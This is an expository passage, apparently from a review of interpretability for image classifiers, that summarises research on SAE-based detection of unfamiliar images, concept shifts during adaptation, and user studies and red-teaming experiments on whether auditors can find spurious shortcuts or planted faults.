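A dictionary's poor fit to new images could be a useful warning. Karmacharya and colleagues built a detector on this idea. For every ImageNet category, they averaged the SAE's activations over that category's training photographs. When the classifier labels a new image, the detector computes the cosine similarity between the image's SAE activations and the average for the predicted category, then averages this similarity over several layers. A low value means that the image is probably unfamiliar. For example, if zebras activate "animal" and "stripes" equally, and a striped deckchair that the classifier calls a zebra activates only "stripes", the similarity is 0.71 instead of 1.

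Averaged over eight datasets of unfamiliar images, the detector's AUC was 0.924 for a vision transformer, compared with 0.894 for the best of seven older methods. For ResNet-50, the detector was only slightly better, at 0.896 compared with 0.893. Earlier layers were especially helpful for detecting blurred or otherwise corrupted photographs. In the last layer, these photographs largely overlapped with normal ones, so someone who examined only that layer might think nothing had changed.

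But the detector is much better at catching images that are obviously strange. For the vision transformer, its AUC was 0.986 for handwritten digits and 0.726 for SSB-Hard, whose categories are similar to ImageNet's. At a threshold that passes 95% of normal images, 84% of the SSB-Hard images also pass. A beaver on a lawn could be even harder to detect, because both are familiar and only the combination is new.

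### When the model is adapted

People often adapt a foundation model to new images, which may change how the model uses its features. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) fitted an SAE to CLIP and compared the model before and after prompt-based adaptation, which tunes a model by learning additional inputs for it. The activations of the SAE's elements changed only slightly. Most of the improvement on common tasks came from changes in how the model connected concepts it already had to its answers.

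After a model is adapted, the name given to one of its elements can still be right even if the explanation of how the model uses that element is now wrong. If someone adapts CLIP to sort fabrics, "stripes" may still be the right name for an element, but the element may now support the answer "deckchair canvas" when it used to support "zebra". An interpreter who checks only what activates the element won't notice this change, so the third check, removing the element, is the one to repeat after every adaptation.

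Concept bottleneck models are built with named concepts, but the names don't protect them from a shift in the data. According to *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts* (2024), recent bottleneck models built on foundation models can be as accurate as classifiers that use all the features, but often only on the kind of data they were trained on. The paper distinguishes low-level shifts from shifts in the concepts themselves, and proposes CONDA, a method that adapts the bottleneck while it is in use. In the three-bird example, dim light might raise every "dark wings" score, which a new cut-off could fix. If the model also has to recognise a crow, it needs another concept, because no adjustment to "dark wings" will separate a crow from a raven.

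CONDA can add new concepts and uses automatic annotation to name them, so the names depend on another set of images. Higher accuracy after adaptation wouldn't show that the old concepts kept their meaning, since leakage can also raise accuracy. Users would also have to retest any corrections.

### Can people find a shortcut before it does harm?

Much of the hope for interpretability is that someone will notice a fault before the model meets the images that expose it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. The participants assessed classifiers of dog breeds, some of which relied on a planted shortcut. The researchers warned one group about possible shortcuts and didn't warn the other. Participants saw heatmaps, TCAV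 scores, the training images with the most influence on an answer, or only the model's predictions. They then rated how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). These are the median ratings:

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
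| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

No group clearly rejected the faulty models without a warning. Among people who were warned, only those who used TCAV clearly rejected them, and TCAV tests a concept that somebody has already chosen. The explanations were of some use to people without a warning, who rated faulty models 3 with any kind of explanation and 4 with none. But a 3 indicates hesitation, and people shown influential training images gave the sound models the same rating.

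Adebayo and colleagues trained a model to estimate age from X-rays of hands, after adding a hospital tag to all the training images of young children. A heatmap can highlight the tag only if the auditor looks at an image that has one. Heatmaps also highlighted the tag in models that didn't rely on it, so they could raise false alarms. When the shortcut was a blurred background instead of a tag, the methods performed poorly even if the researchers knew what to look for.

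Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that explanations often contain the information needed to detect a shortcut, but people fail to see it. They trained a classifier to predict from explanations whether a model relied on a shortcut. On new models trained on images of simple shapes, it was right 71–89% of the time, depending on the shortcut and the type of explanation. It was often right even when the image didn't contain the shortcut.

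This shows that the explanations differ, but the shortcut was not "unknown" in the way it would be to an auditor. The classifier had learned from the explanations of 70 models with that shortcut and 70 without it. An auditor who has to approve a single new model has no such examples, and anyone who could produce them would already know what the shortcut was.

People also have trouble keeping track of many concepts. In an experiment by Ramaswamy and colleagues with 125 people, participants recognised 72% of the relevant concepts in an image when the explanation used eight, but only 57% when it used 32. With eight concepts, they predicted the model's answer correctly 65% of the time, compared with 60% for people who saw only example images. An SAE with thousands of elements would need a good way to choose which ones to show people.

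### Planted faults

If a fault depends on something that no available image contains, auditors have to generate it. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 faults in an ImageNet classifier by altering a small fraction of its training data. Four were triggered by a small picture pasted into the image, such as a strawberry that made the classifier label a red wolf as a goose. Four depended on an overall style, such as wood grain, and four on an ordinary object, such as a fork, which could make the classifier label any photograph containing one as a cicada.

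Nine methods then synthesised or assembled images that pushed the classifier towards the wrong answer. The researchers showed the results to 1,000 people, who picked the real trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. People averaged no more than 50% correct with any single method. They did best when they saw the results of all nine methods together, but the difference was not statistically significant. No method reliably revealed the style triggers. Visualising units inside the network helped less than visualising the output for the wrong category, which suggests that looking at a few internal features is a poor way to find an unexpected fault.

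Even a score of 50% would overstate how well people could find faults in a real audit. If people either recognised the trigger or guessed, that score means they recognised it in only 43% of cases. They also chose from a list that included the right answer, and the researchers had set the methods to look for triggers that caused a particular wrong answer, which an auditor wouldn't know. Casper and colleagues add that planted faults tend to be unusually strong and may be easier to find than natural ones. On the other hand, the participants were members of the public who saw a few pictures, and an expert with time to run experiments might do much better.

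These success rates predate most work with SAEs and with agents such as SAIA, so better tools may have raised them. *SpurLens* (2025), for example, describes a system that automates the search for cues that models of images and text rely on. It ranks photographs by whether a suspected cue is present and compares the model's performance at the two ends of the ranking. For 92.5% of images from one collection and 89.4% from another, people agreed with the system about whether a cue was present. Across 20 pairs of objects and cues, the effects measured with people's labels correlated 0.988 with those measured with the system's own. These figures show that the system measures a named cue well, but not how often it, or a person using it, would find a cue that nobody had suspected.

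The experiment in which MILAN identified text-sensitive units comes closest to a full demonstration, because it used the descriptions to repair the classifier. Misleading words in images had lowered the classifier's accuracy by 11 percentage points, and Hernandez and colleagues recovered 4.9 of those points by switching off 13 units. However, they had used the misleading images to decide how many units to switch off. Without those images, which an auditor wouldn't have before the failure, the gain was 3.1 points. They also knew that the problem was text, and found the units by searching MILAN's descriptions for "text", "word" and "letter". An auditor who didn't suspect text would have had to read 1,024 descriptions, about 300 of which mentioned it, and then realise that sensitivity to text was a fault in a photograph classifier.
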